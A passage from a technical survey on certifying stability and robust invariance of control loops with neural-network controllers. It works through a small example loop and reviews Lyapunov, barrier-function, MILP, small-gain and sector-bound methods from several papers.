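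V also gives an upper bound on convergence time. While |x| is above 1.25, each step reduces it by at least 1 − 0.2|x₀|, so a state that starts at 4.9 must reach the middle region within 183 steps. It actually takes 20, because the steps get larger as the state moves away from 5.

Vincent and Schwager point to published examples of very small stable PWA systems for which several kinds of Lyapunov search fail. They prefer to start from a seed set of states known to converge and repeatedly add the states that lead into it. For the small loop, the seed can be the interval |x| ≤ 1.25, where each step multiplies x by 0.4. Going back one step extends the bound to 1.875, two steps to 2.40, and ten steps to 4.39. The bound approaches 5 but does not reach it in any finite number of steps. This procedure is reliable for PWA systems, but finding the earlier states takes a lot of computation when there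 are many regions.

### Learning from counterexamples

The piecewise methods need a list of regions and transitions, which can be enormous for a loop with a neural network. Chen and colleagues avoid the list by alternating between a learner that proposes a function and a verifier that tests it. Write the closed loop as x⁺ = f(x). For a fixed state x, the change in V = xᵀQx is

f(x)ᵀQf(x) − xᵀQx

This is linear in Q, so each state at which V must decrease gives one linear constraint on the unknown matrix. The method repeats three steps:

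1. The learner takes the states collected so far and considers every Q between 0 and I for which V does not increase at any of them. It proposes the analytic centre of this set, the matrix that minimises a sum of logarithmic penalties for coming close to a constraint. With no states collected, the proposal is Q = ½I.
2. The verifier maximises the change in V over the whole region of interest. It encodes the plant and the network exactly, with 0/1 variables for the plant's regions and the neurons.
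3. If the maximum is negative, V is a Lyapunov function. Otherwise, the state where the maximum occurs is a counterexample, and the learner adds it to the list.

The learner's problem is convex, but the verifier's is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is harder than a MILP because its quadratic objective is neither convex nor concave. Chen and colleagues solve it with the commercial solver Gurobi.

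The learner proposes a central point of the set of remaining matrices so that the new constraint removes a large part of that set, wherever the counterexample lies. If the valid matrices contain a ball of radius ε, the method stops after at most O(n³/ε²) rounds. If there are no valid matrices, the method may never stop, or it may collect a set of states whose constraints no Q satisfies, which proves that no quadratic function exists. The four states used for the two-matrix system form such a set.

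The Lyapunov function V does not change at the origin, so its maximum change over a region containing the origin cannot be negative. The verifier therefore excludes a small box around the origin where the closed-loop dynamics are linear. The eigenvalues of the matrix defining those dynamics determine local stability there.

When a quadratic function of x is too restrictive, Chen and colleagues make V a quadratic function of both x and f(x). This V has a different formula in each region of the loop, but with two state variables it has only 10 unknown coefficients, compared with 3 for a quadratic function of x alone. The verifier has to encode two time steps instead of one.

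They tested the method on two loops, each with two state variables and a network trained to imitate MPC. The first plant is an unstable variant of a double integrator:

```
x⁺ = [ 1.1  1.1 ] x + [ 1   ] u
     [ 0    1.1 ]     [ 0.5 ]
```

Its controller has three hidden layers of 10 neurons, trained on 650 samples. The second plant is a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall, which gives it two modes, and its controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each loop they took a reference set, which for the double integrator was the region of attraction under the original MPC. They then looked for the largest scaled copy on which the method succeeded:

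| Loop | Function | Scale | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum and wall | quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum and wall | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 s |

A scale of 1.00 means that V decreases throughout the reference set, but the certified region is only a level set of V inside it. To certify the whole set for the double integrator, Chen and colleagues added a final step that replaces the network's output with the nearest control input that keeps the next state in the set. This makes the set invariant, and the method then took 64 seconds to prove convergence from every state in it.

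In the first run in the table, the largest change in V outside the excluded box was −7 × 10⁻⁷, at the edge of the box. V is only about 6 × 10⁻⁵ there, so a small change is expected, but the proof depends on the solver being accurate at that scale.

### Certifying the region first

One advantage of having an invariant set, as the extra projection step showed, is that the Lyapunov function no longer has to supply one through its level sets. *SEROAISE* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2025) bases its method on this separation of the invariant set from the Lyapunov function. The method applies to continuous-time PWA systems, where a rule gives the rate of change ẋ, and uses only linear programs with conditions at vertices.

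The first linear program looks for a continuous piecewise-affine function h, called a barrier function, whose set S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is invariant. Along every trajectory, h must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the border of S this becomes ḣ ≥ 0, so no trajectory can cross it outwards. Outside S the condition forces h to rise, which is unnecessary for invariance and rules out some larger sets. Samanipour and Poonawala therefore give α a smaller slope for negative h and reduce that slope in each round.

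The method then enlarges S. If ḣ is clearly positive at a border vertex in every adjoining cell, the trajectories there point strictly inwards, and Samanipour and Poonawala prove that a larger invariant set contains that vertex in its interior. Their proof does not cover systems whose trajectories can slide along a border between cells. The next linear program must keep every vertex already inside S, add these border vertices, and exclude vertices at the edge of the domain where trajectories point outwards. If no solution meets all the conditions, the method splits the cells that caused the failure and tries again.

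Once S has stopped growing, a second linear program searches for a continuous piecewise-affine function V that decreases along every trajectory in S, except at the origin. V does not need to be positive. Because V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, V has a minimum on S and cannot keep decreasing at a steady rate. A trajectory that stays in S must therefore approach the origin, the only point where V stops decreasing, so all of S belongs to the region of attraction.

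The three main examples show how quickly the number of cells can grow:

| Loop | State variables | Neurons | Cells at start | Cells at end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 2 | 15 | 93 | 162 | 26 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 35 | 345 | 2,922 | 157 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 15 | 183 | 45,896 | 4,178 s |

For path following and the pendulum, the certified regions were larger than those of two earlier methods based on neural Lyapunov functions. But the networks in these examples are learned models of the whole closed loop, and Samanipour and Poonawala do not bound the error between the models and the actual closed loop. The regions are therefore certified only for the learned models, which weakens the comparison.

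The cart-pole example is less demanding than one would expect from its 45,896 cells, which come from fitting a ReLU network to a linear rule. The plant is linearised, and the original controller is linear with a limit of 60 on the input. The input never exceeds 48.5 in the domain, so the limit never takes effect and the original loop is linear there. The eigenvalues of one matrix show that this loop is stable.

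### Stability without robustness

In discrete time V can jump at the border between two regions, and the conditions of Biswas and colleagues allow this. Such a function can prove stability for a loop that an arbitrarily small disturbance prevents from settling. Consider

x⁺ = 1 if x > 1, and x⁺ = 0 otherwise

Every state reaches zero within two steps. Let V = |x| for x ≤ 1 and V = x + 1 for x > 1. Then V falls by |x| at each step, which satisfies the conditions of the vertex method with α = ρ = 1. But under a constant disturbance δ > 0, however small, a state that starts at 1 + δ stays there, because the rule maps it to 1 and the disturbance moves it back to 1 + δ.

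The proof fails because V jumps from 1 to 2 at x = 1. Without disturbance, the next state is 1, where V = 1, but even the smallest disturbance to the right raises V above 2 and cancels the whole decrease. Lazar, Heemels and Teel (2009) drew attention to this problem in *Lyapunov Functions, Stability and Input-to-State Stability Subtleties for Discrete-Time Discontinuous Systems*.

Requiring V to be continuous fixes this problem. A follow-up paper, *Further input-to-state stability subtleties for discrete-time systems*, connects a continuous Lyapunov function with input-to-state stability on closed and bounded sets. Input-to-state stability means that a disturbance can keep the state away from the origin only by a distance that shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The result covers both errors in the state the rule receives and disturbances added to its output. It holds because a small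 disturbance changes a continuous V only slightly. Away from the origin, the guaranteed decrease is larger than this change, so V still falls.

V must fall by at least a guaranteed amount, such as ρ|x|, at each step. In the example, the continuous function V = |x| also falls at every step, but for x > 1 it falls only by x − 1, which vanishes as x approaches 1. No continuous V can fall by at least ρ|x| for every x > 1, because the decrease V(x) − V(1) approaches zero as x approaches 1 from above.

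In the vertex method, continuity needs only extra linear equations that make neighbouring pieces agree at their shared vertices. SEROAISE includes these equations, and Chen and colleagues' functions are continuous whenever the closed loop is. The function for the stable two-matrix system is also continuous, although the system is discontinuous where |a| = |b|. At (1, 1), a tiny measurement error could select the wrong matrix, but V falls from 5 to 4 with either matrix.

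A continuous plant with a ReLU controller has no jumps, so the problem does not arise in this form. It can arise when the plant has discrete modes, or when the controller picks from a list of actions, as ACAS Xu does. In these cases, a continuous Lyapunov function V guarantees that the loop tolerates some disturbance, but the amount requires a separate calculation.

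## Invariant sets under bounded disturbance

Invariant sets show how much disturbance a loop tolerates. No disturbance in W can move the state out of an RPI set, and two of these sets are particularly useful:

- The maximal RPI set is the largest one inside the permitted states C. It contains exactly those starting states from which the loop respects the constraints forever, whatever the disturbance does.
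- The minimal RPI set is the closed RPI set that lies inside every other closed and bounded one. No proof can promise that the state will settle in a smaller set.

The maximal set always exists, though it may be empty, because the union of RPI sets is also RPI. A minimal set does not always exist. For example, if a loop has two separate resting points, each can have its own small RPI set, and neither contains the other.

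### How much disturbance the small loop tolerates

The update rule of the small loop is increasing and symmetric about zero. For the interval |x| ≤ m, the worst case is therefore a state at m with w = d, or its mirror image. The interval is RPI exactly when that next state is at most m:

0.4m + d ≤ m if m ≤ 1.25, which gives m ≥ d/0.6

1.2m − 1 + d ≤ m if m ≥ 1.25, which gives m ≤ 5(1 − d)

With d = 0.1, the minimal set is |x| ≤ 1/6. The maximal set is |x| ≤ 4.5, provided C is bounded and contains this interval. If the state starts above 4.5 and w stays at 0.1, its distance from 4.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so no bounded RPI set can contain such a state.

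| Disturbance bound d | Minimal set | Maximal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | \|x\| ≤ 0.167 | \|x\| ≤ 4.5 |
| 0.3 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 3.5 |
| 0.6 | \|x\| ≤ 1 | \|x\| ≤ 2 |
| 0.75 | \|x\| ≤ 1.25 | \|x\| ≤ 1.25 |

The two sets meet at d = 0.75, and for larger d no bounded RPI set exists. Without disturbance, one step reduces |x| by 0.6|x| in the middle region and by 1 − 0.2|x| outside it. The reduction reaches its maximum of 0.75 at |x| = 1.25. Under a constant disturbance of 0.8, a state that starts at 0 therefore rises by at least 0.05 per step and grows without bound.

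### Settling near the origin

Under persistent disturbance the state does not converge to zero, so weaker claims replace convergence. Input-to-state stability (ISS) requires a bound of the form

|x_k| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + γ(d)

Here β grows with |x₀| and shrinks to zero as k increases, while γ grows with d and γ(0) = 0. The influence of the starting state fades, and what remains depends only on the size of the disturbance. For starts with |x₀| ≤ 1.25 and any d up to 0.75, the small loop satisfies

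|x_k| ≤ 0.4ᵏ|x₀| + d/0.6

This is a local property, because a start at 6 diverges even without disturbance.

A loop is ultimately bounded in a fixed set T, uniformly in F, if every trajectory that starts in F enters T after finitely many steps and then stays there. With d = 0.1, every trajectory of the small loop that starts in |x| ≤ 4.4 is inside |x| ≤ 0.17 after 26 steps. T must be slightly larger than the minimal set because a trajectory under constant w = 0.1 can approach 1/6 from above without reaching it.

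### Checking a candidate set by optimisation

For larger networks and plants, Teichrib and Schulze Darup compute invariant sets with mixed-integer linear programs. Their networks use maxout neurons, which output the largest of several affine functions and include ReLU as the special case max(0, z).

Their MILP for one step of the loop combines the encodings of plant and network with a bound on the disturbance. If Gᵢw ≤ gᵢ describes the disturbances that can occur in region i, and γᵢ = 1 marks the region that applies, this bound is

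Gᵢw ≤ gᵢ + M(1 − γᵢ)

The solver can therefore choose only disturbances that are possible in the current region.

The objective comes from the support function of a set, which gives the set's extent in a direction v, the largest value of v·x over all its points x. To get the support function of the one-step reachable set of F, the solver maximises v·x⁺ over all states in F and all disturbances. Let F be a polyhedron with faces Hⱼx ≤ hⱼ. Then F is RPI exactly when

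max Hⱼx⁺ ≤ hⱼ for every face j

The check is exact and requires solving one MILP per face. For the small loop and the interval |x| ≤ 2 with d = 0.1, both programs return 1.5, which is less than 2, so the interval is RPI.

### From the constraints to a safe set

The check needs a candidate. The reachable set itself can be a complicated union of polyhedra, so Teichrib and Schulze Darup enclose it in the smallest polyhedron whose faces point in directions chosen beforehand. This again takes one MILP per direction. If R(F) is the enclosing polyhedron, their iteration is

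F₀ = C

Fₖ₊₁ = R(Fₖ) ∩ C

The iteration stops when R(Fₖ) ⊆ Fₖ, and Fₖ is then an RPI set inside the constraints. It is certain to stop if applying R repeatedly to C, without the intersection, ever gives a set inside C.

That condition can fail even when a large RPI set exists. Suppose the small loop has d = 0.1 and permitted states |x| ≤ 6. The next states reach 6.3, and intersecting them with C gives |x| ≤ 6 again, so the iteration never makes progress. It removes only states that no trajectory reaches, so it can keep states from which a trajectory leaves C. Starting from |x| ≤ 4, the iteration stops immediately because the next states reach only 3.9.

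Finding the maximal set requires working backwards and removing every state that some disturbance can push out. For a PWA loop, the remaining states can form many separate polyhedra, and the process may never end. In the small loop, the bound shrinks from 6 to 5.75 and then 5.54, approaching 4.5 without reaching it. Teichrib and Schulze Darup acknowledge that their method cannot compute the maximal set.

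The choice of directions can also determine whether the iteration succeeds. For example, suppose C is the square |a| ≤ 1, |b| ≤ 1, and each step of the loop rotates the state (a, b) by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent. Every trajectory converges, but the smallest box around the rotated and shrunk square extends to 1.27 in each direction, so with box directions the iteration keeps returning the original square. With eight directions 45 degrees apart, the first iteration cuts off the corners, and the resulting octagon is invariant.

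### From the safe set to a terminal set

The next step is to find a small RPI set in which every trajectory from the safe set ends up. For a stable linear loop, one can start at the origin and let the reachable set grow towards the minimal RPI set. In a PWA loop, trajectories from the safe set may never enter the set that grows out of the origin. Teichrib and Schulze Darup therefore shrink the safe set S₀ by applying R repeatedly, so that Sₖ₊₁ = R(Sₖ). Each set lies inside the one before it, so each is RPI. The iteration stops when

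Sₖ/(1 + ε) ⊆ R(Sₖ/(1 + ε))

for a small tolerance ε. If this slightly smaller copy of Sₖ lies inside its own image, it also lies inside every later image. The limit of the sequence therefore contains the copy, which makes Sₖ larger than the limit by at most a factor of 1 + ε. In the small loop with d = 0.1, a start from |x| ≤ 4 and a tolerance of 0.001 lead to |x| ≤ 0.1668 after 20 steps.

Their main theorem adds one condition, that αSₖ ⊆ Sₖ₋₁ for some α > 1. Then the terminal set Sₖ is asymptotically stable, its region of attraction includes the whole safe set, and the state and input constraints hold at every step. The proof that trajectories enter the terminal set within k steps and stay there does not need α. The extra condition guarantees that trajectories starting just outside the terminal set do not first move far from it.

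Tightening the tolerance makes this condition harder to satisfy, because the last iterations barely shrink the set. The theorem also assumes that the network's output stays within the input limits for every permitted state. A designer can ensure this by adding layers that project the output onto the allowed inputs.

### A plant with four regions

The main test case has two state variables, one input and a different matrix in each quadrant of the state space. Each state variable must stay between −10 and 10, and the input between −1 and 1. Teichrib and Schulze Darup trained a maxout network with three layers of three neurons on 1,000 random states to imitate an MPC controller with a ten-step horizon. The MPC design assumed no disturbance, but the analysis allowed a disturbance of up to 0.15 in each state variable.

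With box directions, the first iteration gave a safe set, the box from −7.3 to 8.91 in one variable and from −10 to 8.52 in the other. The terminal set computation used eight directions and a tolerance of 0.001, and stopped after 51 iterations with a small set around the origin.

One step needs 31 binary variables, 4 for the plant and 27 for the network. A single program for all 51 steps would need 1,581, and its solution time could grow exponentially with the number of steps. The method instead solves 408 small programs, one for each direction in each iteration, plus those for the stopping condition. Each enclosing polyhedron may be larger than the true reachable set, so the final set may be larger too.

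They also simulated 100 random disturbance sequences from each of two corners of the safe set, and all trajectories entered the terminal set. From one corner, the disturbance sometimes pushed the state into a different quadrant from the undisturbed trajectory, and the two trajectories moved far apart before reaching the terminal set. The reachable sets include these cases because the solver can choose any disturbance and the region it leads to.

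The stability condition held with α = 1 + 9 × 10⁻⁷, a very small margin. MILP solvers commonly accept constraint violations of about 10⁻⁶, so the stability result depends on the solver being more accurate than usual. The safe set and the convergence into the terminal set do not depend on α, although their inclusion checks also need accurate optima.

### A network that imitates a stabilising controller

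The second route starts from a controller already known to stabilise the plant. If a network imitates it, the difference between their outputs acts on the plant like a disturbance. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, apply this idea to MPC for linear plants x⁺ = Ax + Bu. With e(x) as the network's output minus the MPC input, the loop becomes

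x⁺ = Ax + B·u_MPC(x) + B·e(x)

In the small loop, an imitation error of up to 0.05 raises the total disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.15. The maximal set shrinks from |x| ≤ 4.5 to |x| ≤ 4.25, and the minimal set grows from |x| ≤ 1/6 to |x| ≤ 0.25.

For larger systems, the optimal cost of the MPC problem serves as the Lyapunov function V. Without error, each step reduces V to at most q·V, with q below 1. An error adds at most LΔ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V and Δ is the largest possible size of B·e(x). The level set V ≤ c is then RPI whenever

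qc + LΔ ≤ c

If the worst-case error is below a threshold derived from this inequality, the state stays within the constraints and converges to a neighbourhood of the origin. In the small loop without outside disturbance, V = |x| on |x| ≤ 4 gives q = 0.95 and L = 1, so the inequality allows errors up to 0.2, which is the exact limit for that interval. But for an error of 0.1, it guarantees only that the state settles in |x| ≤ 2, although the minimal set is |x| ≤ 1/6. This bound is loose because the proof uses one value of q everywhere, while the loop contracts much more strongly near the origin than at the edge.

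Convergence to the origin itself needs a second condition. The error must be zero at the origin and grow slowly around it. Near the origin, MPC acts like a linear controller, and the powers of the resulting loop matrix satisfy ‖(A + BK)ᵏ‖ ≤ ςλᵏ for some λ below 1. Fabiani and Goulart require the error's Lipschitz constant to be less than

−λ ln λ / (s·ς)

where s accounts for the size of B and the choice of norm. For the small loop, λ = 0.4 and s = ς = 1, so the threshold is 0.37. The loop actually tolerates any constant below 0.6, because 0.4|x| + 0.6|x| = |x|. A network can therefore fail the test and still stabilise the plant.

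### Computing the imitation error

Fabiani and Goulart compute the worst-case error and its Lipschitz constant with two MILPs. The first represents the MPC input, which is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. At the optimum, each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero. A binary variable for each constraint selects between these cases, and the remaining optimality conditions are linear. The MILP also includes the usual encoding of the network, and it maximises the difference between the network's output and the MPC input. Its solution gives the worst-case error and the state where it occurs, which the designer can add to the training data.

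Computing the Lipschitz constant requires the slopes of both controllers. To find the slope of MPC, the second program fixes the choice of active constraints, shifts the state by one unit along each axis in turn, and solves the same linear conditions again. The resulting change in u for each shift is one column of the gain matrix. The program then maximises the norm of the difference between this matrix and the network's Jacobian.

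The test plants were chains of two to four masses with springs and dampers between them and to the walls at both ends. They had four to eight state variables and up to three inputs, each limited to the range from −1 to 1. The networks had between 41 and 73 neurons, including the outputs:

| Case | Worst error | Threshold | Lipschitz constant of error | Threshold | Time for both MILPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
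| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 s |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 225 s |
| c | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1,457 s |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 868 s |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,119 s |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3,497 s |

Every network passed the error test, but cases c and f failed the Lipschitz test by a wide margin. In simulations from 1,000 random starts, those two still had an average cost only about 0.001 percent above that of MPC. Each run ended once the state was within 0.001 of the origin, so the simulations do not show whether the state would have converged to the origin.

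The MILP results are exact, but the thresholds for the worst error are weaker evidence. They are not proved, because Fabiani and Goulart numerically estimated the Lipschitz constant of V and the size of its largest permitted level set. The plants are also easy to stabilise, since springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. In cases a and b, a network that always outputs zero would have an error of at most 1 and pass the test.

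The method is still useful when writing out the MPC law takes too long. For case b, an existing toolbox took 810 seconds to list the law's 9,161 regions, and for cases c to f it did not finish within an hour.

### Plants with uncertain matrices

The same approach works when the plant's matrices are uncertain. In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) consider polytopic uncertainty, where A and B can be any weighted average of finitely many known pairs and can change at every step. The original controller comes with a polyhedral invariant set S. Their Lyapunov function Ψ(x) is the factor by which one has to scale S so that x lies on its border. The original controller reduces Ψ to at most λΨ at each step, and a worst-case imitation error ē adds at most τē:

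Ψ(x⁺) ≤ λΨ(x) + τē

The constant τ follows from the faces of S and the known B matrices, so computing this threshold does not require a numerical estimate of a Lyapunov function's Lipschitz constant. If the error is small enough, every trajectory that starts in S ends up in a scaled-down copy of S. The result guarantees ultimate boundedness but not convergence to the origin.

All ten of their examples passed. The worst-case errors were at least 11 times smaller than the thresholds, and the final sets were between 1 and 9 percent of the size of S in each direction. Computing each error took between 76 and 164 seconds. These examples have only two state variables and one input, so they provide little evidence of how the method scales.

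### Tube MPC

Tube MPC accounts for the disturbance in the controller's design by planning a nominal trajectory z without disturbance and using feedback to keep the real state x close to it. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, let the nominal plan be z⁺ = 1.2z + v and the actual input u = v − 0.8(x − z). The error e = x − z then follows e⁺ = 0.4e + w, so x stays within 1/6 of z if it starts there. This interval around z is the tube. The feedback uses at most 0.8/6 ≈ 0.13 of the input limit |u| ≤ 1, which leaves about |v| ≤ 0.87 for the plan. The plan must also keep z at least 1/6 away from every state constraint.

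With a PWA plant, x and z can lie in different regions, and their difference then no longer follows one linear rule. Teichrib and Schulze Darup cite *Robust tube-based MPC of constrained piecewise affine systems with bounded additive disturbances* (Ghasemi and Afzalian, 2017), which adapts the method to such plants. The controller must solve a mixed-integer program at every time step. A network that imitates it is faster, but tube MPC's guarantees do not automatically carry over to the network.

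### Changing the coordinates

A certification authority may receive a finished network from a vendor, with no MPC law for it to imitate. For this case, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use α,β-CROWN to prove that the loop maps a box of states into itself. However, a stable loop may have no invariant box. The rotating loop above has none except the origin, because the image of any other box extends beyond that box in at least one direction.

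Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network T that changes the coordinates. They fix a cube in the new coordinates and adjust T until the loop appears to map this cube into itself. The training penalises trajectories that leave the cube within a few steps. It uses random states from the interior and the boundary, states found by an adversarial search, and difficult boundary states from earlier rounds. α,β-CROWN then checks the combined function

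z⁺ = T(g(T⁻¹(z)))

over the whole cube, where g is the loop's update rule. If the answer is "holds", applying T⁻¹ to the cube gives an invariant set in the original coordinates, usually with curved borders. Training can fail to produce a suitable T, but it cannot make the proof unsound.

Song and colleagues report that the method found an invariant set for all 45 test systems, while the baseline found none. They adapted the baseline from a method designed to train the controller and a Lyapunov function together, rather than to work with a fixed controller. Their model contains no disturbance, so the sets are invariant but not robustly invariant. To obtain an RPI set, the verifier would also have to check every w in W, for example by treating w as another input to the combined function.

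## Sensitivity bounds inside the feedback loop

Used directly in the small loop, the controller's Lipschitz constant of 0.8 proves nothing about stability. The network outputs 0 at x = 0, so |u| ≤ 0.8|x| and

|x⁺| ≤ 1.2|x| + 0.8|x| + d = 2|x| + d

This bound allows the state to double at every step. It also holds for the controller u = +0.8x, under which the state does double. Both controllers have the same Lipschitz constant because the constant does not depend on the direction in which u pushes the state.

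### The small-gain theorem

The gain of a system is the largest ratio between the size of its output signal and the size of its input signal. By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because any disturbance then shrinks on each trip around the loop. If we measure a signal's size by its largest absolute value over time, the plant x⁺ = ax + u with |a| < 1 has gain 1 + |a| + |a|² + … = 1/(1 − |a|) from u to x.

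The small plant, with a = 1.2, has no finite gain, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) handles unstable plants by moving a linear part of the controller into the plant. In the small loop, writing the controller as u = −0.8x + p(x) turns the plant into x⁺ = 0.4x + p(x) + w, which has gain 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The remainder p is zero for |x| ≤ 1.25 and has slope 0.8 beyond that.

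On an interval |x| ≤ r with r above 1.25, there are two ways to measure p:

- Its Lipschitz constant is 0.8. The product of the gains is 1.33, and the test fails.
- The ratio |p(x)|/|x| is at most 0.8 − 1/r. The product is below 1 whenever r < 5, which gives the whole region of attraction.

The Lipschitz constant compares every pair of states, but stability of the origin requires comparing each state only with zero, as the ratio does. No test can succeed for all r, because the undisturbed loop also has an equilibrium at x = 5.

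### Sector bounds

A sector bound keeps the direction of u as well. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β, or equivalently

(φ(z) − αz)(βz − φ(z)) ≥ 0

The bound is local if it holds only on an interval. On |x| ≤ r, with r at least 1.25, the small controller acts as u = −kx, where k depends on x and lies between 1/r and 0.8. Each step without disturbance multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, which lies between 0.4 and 1.2 − 1/r. This factor is below 1 on the whole interval exactly when r < 5.

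For more state variables, the sector inequality can enter a Lyapunov proof through the S-procedure. Let q = −u and r = 4, so that q lies between 0.25x and 0.8x. With V = x² and a multiplier of 3,

(1.2x − q)² − x² + 3(q − 0.25x)(0.8x − q) = −0.16x² + 0.75xq − 2q²

The right-hand side is negative unless x and q are both zero. The product of the two brackets is never negative on |x| ≤ 4, so V must decrease there.

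### One sector for each neuron

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply this argument to every neuron of a network. Let Δx, Δu, Δz and Δa be the deviations of the state, the control input, the neuron inputs and the neuron outputs from their equilibrium values. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the method looks for a function V = ΔxᵀPΔx and non-negative multipliers, collected in a diagonal matrix T, such that

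```
R₁ᵀ [ AᵀPA − P   AᵀPB ] R₁  +  R₂ᵀ [ −2αβT     (α + β)T ] R₂  ≺  0
    [ BᵀPA       BᵀPB ]            [ (α + β)T   −2T     ]
```

The diagonal matrices α and β contain the neurons' sector bounds. R₁ converts (Δx, Δa) into (Δx, Δu), so the left term is the change in V. R₂ converts (Δx, Δa) into (Δz, Δa), so the right term is the weighted sum of the sector inequalities. With α = 0 and β = 1, the right term becomes the slope restriction from LipSDP, applied to the difference from the equilibrium.

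Local sectors hold only while each neuron's input stays in its assumed range. A second condition therefore keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the ranges of the first layer:

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ hᵢ² for every first-layer neuron i

Here Wᵢ contains the neuron's incoming weights and hᵢ is the half-width of its range. Interval propagation gives the ranges for later layers. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the sectors hold, V falls, and the next state is in the ellipsoid too. The ellipsoid is therefore invariant and lies within the region of attraction. The solver minimizes the trace of P over all valid solutions, which favours a large ellipsoid.

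In the small network, the neuron inputs at x = 0 are 1 and −1, so the sector lines must pass through the neurons' equilibrium points instead of the origin. Yin and colleagues call these offset sectors. On |x| ≤ r they are:

| Neuron | Sector | Where the loose end occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 1/(0.8r) to 1 | lower end at x = −r |
| 2 | from 0 to 1 − 1/(0.8r) | upper end at x = r |

The matrix inequality treats the neurons as independent, so it combines the lowest slope of neuron 1 with the highest slope of neuron 2, although these occur at opposite ends of the interval. This lowers the bound on k from 1/r to 2/r − 0.8, so the proof succeeds only for r < 2. The method therefore certifies |x| < 2, while the true region is |x| < 5.

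Describing the controller as a single saturation function avoids this loss and gives r < 5 again. Yin and colleagues do this for the actuator in their first example, an inverted pendulum whose motor torque cannot exceed 0.7 newton-metres. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning and has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The plant is nonlinear because gravity acts through the sine of the pendulum's angle θ. To fit this into the method, they write sin θ = θ − q and bound q between 0 and 0.087θ for |θ| ≤ 0.73, or about 42 degrees. The solver found an ellipse of starting states that satisfies this limit on θ and the ranges of the first layer.

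Narrow ranges give tight sectors but confine the ellipsoid to a small region. Widening them loosens the sectors until the proof fails. The paper suggests trying a grid of widths and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

The pendulum proof uses a more general version of the theorem, which allows the plant to have uncertain parts such as time delays or unmodelled dynamics. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes each uncertain part by requiring a quadratic expression in its filtered inputs and outputs to have a non-negative running sum at every time step. IQCs can also link a neuron's values at consecutive time steps, which constrains the neuron more tightly than a sector does. This adds one state variable per neuron, or 64 for the pendulum's controller, and makes P correspondingly larger.

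### Describing ReLU exactly with polynomials

Sectors approximate a neuron even though its formula is known. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, build on earlier work that replaces them with a semialgebraic set, a set that polynomial equations and inequalities define. For a = ReLU(z) the description is exact:

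a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0

The equation forces a to be either 0 or z, without the binary variable that a mixed-integer program needs.

In the small loop at x = 4, the sectors for r = 4 allow any a₁ from 2 to 4.2 and any a₂ from 0 to 2.2, so they permit u = 1.2, which would push the state further away. The polynomial constraints rule this out because they allow only a₁ = 4.2 and a₂ = 2.2, which give the true value u = −1.

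A semidefinite program then searches for a Lyapunov function, using sums of squares to prove the polynomial inequalities. This condition is only sufficient, even with an exact description of the network, and the matrices grow quickly with the degree, as they do for piecewise-affine loops. The model's variables are the state, the neuron outputs and the control input at two consecutive steps, which total 134 for a network as large as the pendulum's. Quadratic expressions in these variables need a matrix with 135 rows, and general expressions of degree four need one with 9,180.

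No polynomial equation describes tanh, so this approach must use sectors and similar bounds for tanh networks. Detailleur and colleagues propose two new activation functions that behave like tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) but have exact polynomial descriptions. These functions help a designer who can still choose the activation function, but not someone certifying a finished tanh network. Detailleur and colleagues also allow a richer family of Lyapunov functions and optimise the estimated region of attraction directly, which earlier versions did only indirectly.

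### Comparing two trajectories

The methods so far measure the distance to a known equilibrium. Biases or a persistent disturbance can move that equilibrium or remove it. Incremental analysis avoids the problem by comparing trajectories with each other. A loop is incrementally convergent if, under the same inputs, any two trajectories approach each other:

‖x_k − x′_k‖ → 0 as k → ∞, for all starting states x₀ and x′₀

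The small loop does not have this property, since trajectories that start at 0 and 5 both stay where they are. Even inside the region of attraction, two trajectories can temporarily move apart. The states 3 and 4 move to 2.6 and 3.8 in one step, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.2. A certificate that requires the gap to shrink at every step covers only |x| ≤ 1.25.

Incremental convergence also does not imply that trajectories converge to a point. Under x⁺ = 0.5x + (−1)ᵏ, all trajectories merge into an oscillation between −2/3 and 2/3. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that their condition does not guarantee convergence to a point when the uncertain part of the plant varies with time. If one trajectory does converge to a point, all others converge to the same point.

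A related quantity measures sensitivity to inputs. Let e be an output of interest and d, in this definition, the disturbance signal itself. The loop has incremental gain at most g if, for every pair of trajectories and every K,

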